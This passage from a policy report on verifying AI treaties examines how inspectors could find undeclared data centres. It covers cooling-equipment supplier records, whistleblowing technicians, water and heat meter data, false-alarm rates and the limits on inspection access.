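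Supplier records could help an inspector find operators who don't register. Baker's earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment used to build and run data centres. For cooling, this would work best with specialised products. Many chiller buyers would be hospitals and hotels, but most customers for cold plates and coolant distribution units would be data centres. The verifier could remove the declared sites from a list of these customers and ask about the rest.

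Such a list would miss air-cooled servers, including some with H100s, and equipment sold before the reporting began. Manufacturers would also have to reveal their customers, which they would rather keep from competitors. But a few manufacturers would do the reporting instead of thousands of businesses. The US government's Blue Lantern programme, which Wasil and colleagues describe, is a precedent. Officials check buyers of American defence equipment before they license a sale and again after the goods arrive.

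People who install and service cooling equipment know things that sales records don't show. A technician may know both how much heat a building gives off and what produces it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, lists heating and air-conditioning technicians and hardware vendors among the people involved in setting up and running data centres. Rahman rates whistleblower programmes as the least burdensome of the measures he assesses, because people outside the operation have nothing to report or install. The US agency that regulates financial markets already pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports.

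### Meter data and the right to inspect

Water and heat meters can greatly improve an estimate for a suspected site, but are much less suitable for searching for unknown sites. Baker and colleagues compare the resources AI development needs by how specialised they are, because inspectors can monitor a specialised resource without examining unrelated activities. They rate AI chips as relatively specialised and water as not specialised at all. An inspector who searched water bills would mostly learn about laundries, restaurants and hotels, and detailed meter readings can reveal when a business is busy.

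Utilities could keep most of this information private by running the search themselves. The verifier might ask only for the addresses of commercial customers whose water use stays high on winter nights. If 1% of 100,000 customers met that condition, the search would still expose 1,000 businesses to questions. A more proportionate rule would let inspectors request the full records for one address once they had other grounds for suspicion. Heat meters raise fewer privacy problems because few sites sell heat.

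Inspectors are more likely to find an undeclared site when they start with a better list of suspect buildings. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. If inspectors visited 18 buildings flagged by the single test, each with a 0.9% chance of being an undeclared site, they would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one. That would rise to about 85% if each building had a 10% chance of being an undeclared site.

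A national regulator might tolerate a false-alarm rate that would overwhelm a treaty body, at least for one round of inspections. Two inspectors could check most buildings in half a day, so 1,000 false alarms would take about 1,000 person-days, or four to five years of one person's time. But the visits would interrupt about 1,000 innocent businesses to find nine sites.

Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in steps: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown of the computers. The first step should be enough for most cooling anomalies, because the operator of a cold store, for example, can easily explain why its fans run at night. If written requests cleared 90% of the innocent buildings, inspectors would need to visit the remaining 100 or so, along with any of the nine real sites whose operators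 had not given a convincing false answer.

Access is harder when the building belongs to a foreign state. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice on suspicion of a violation. The nuclear test-ban treaty, which has not entered into force, would allow inspectors to search up to 1,000 square kilometres. An area that size could contain hundreds of cooling towers, so inspectors would still need a way to choose which buildings to inspect.

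To protect trade secrets, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only the access they need to rule out a violation. For a building suspected because of its heat, that access could be very limited. If the operator says it is a cold store, inspectors need to see the refrigerated rooms and check that they account for the electricity, but they don't need the customer list. A military data centre is harder to clear this way, because inspectors would have to establish which chips it contains, and the state may consider even that secret.
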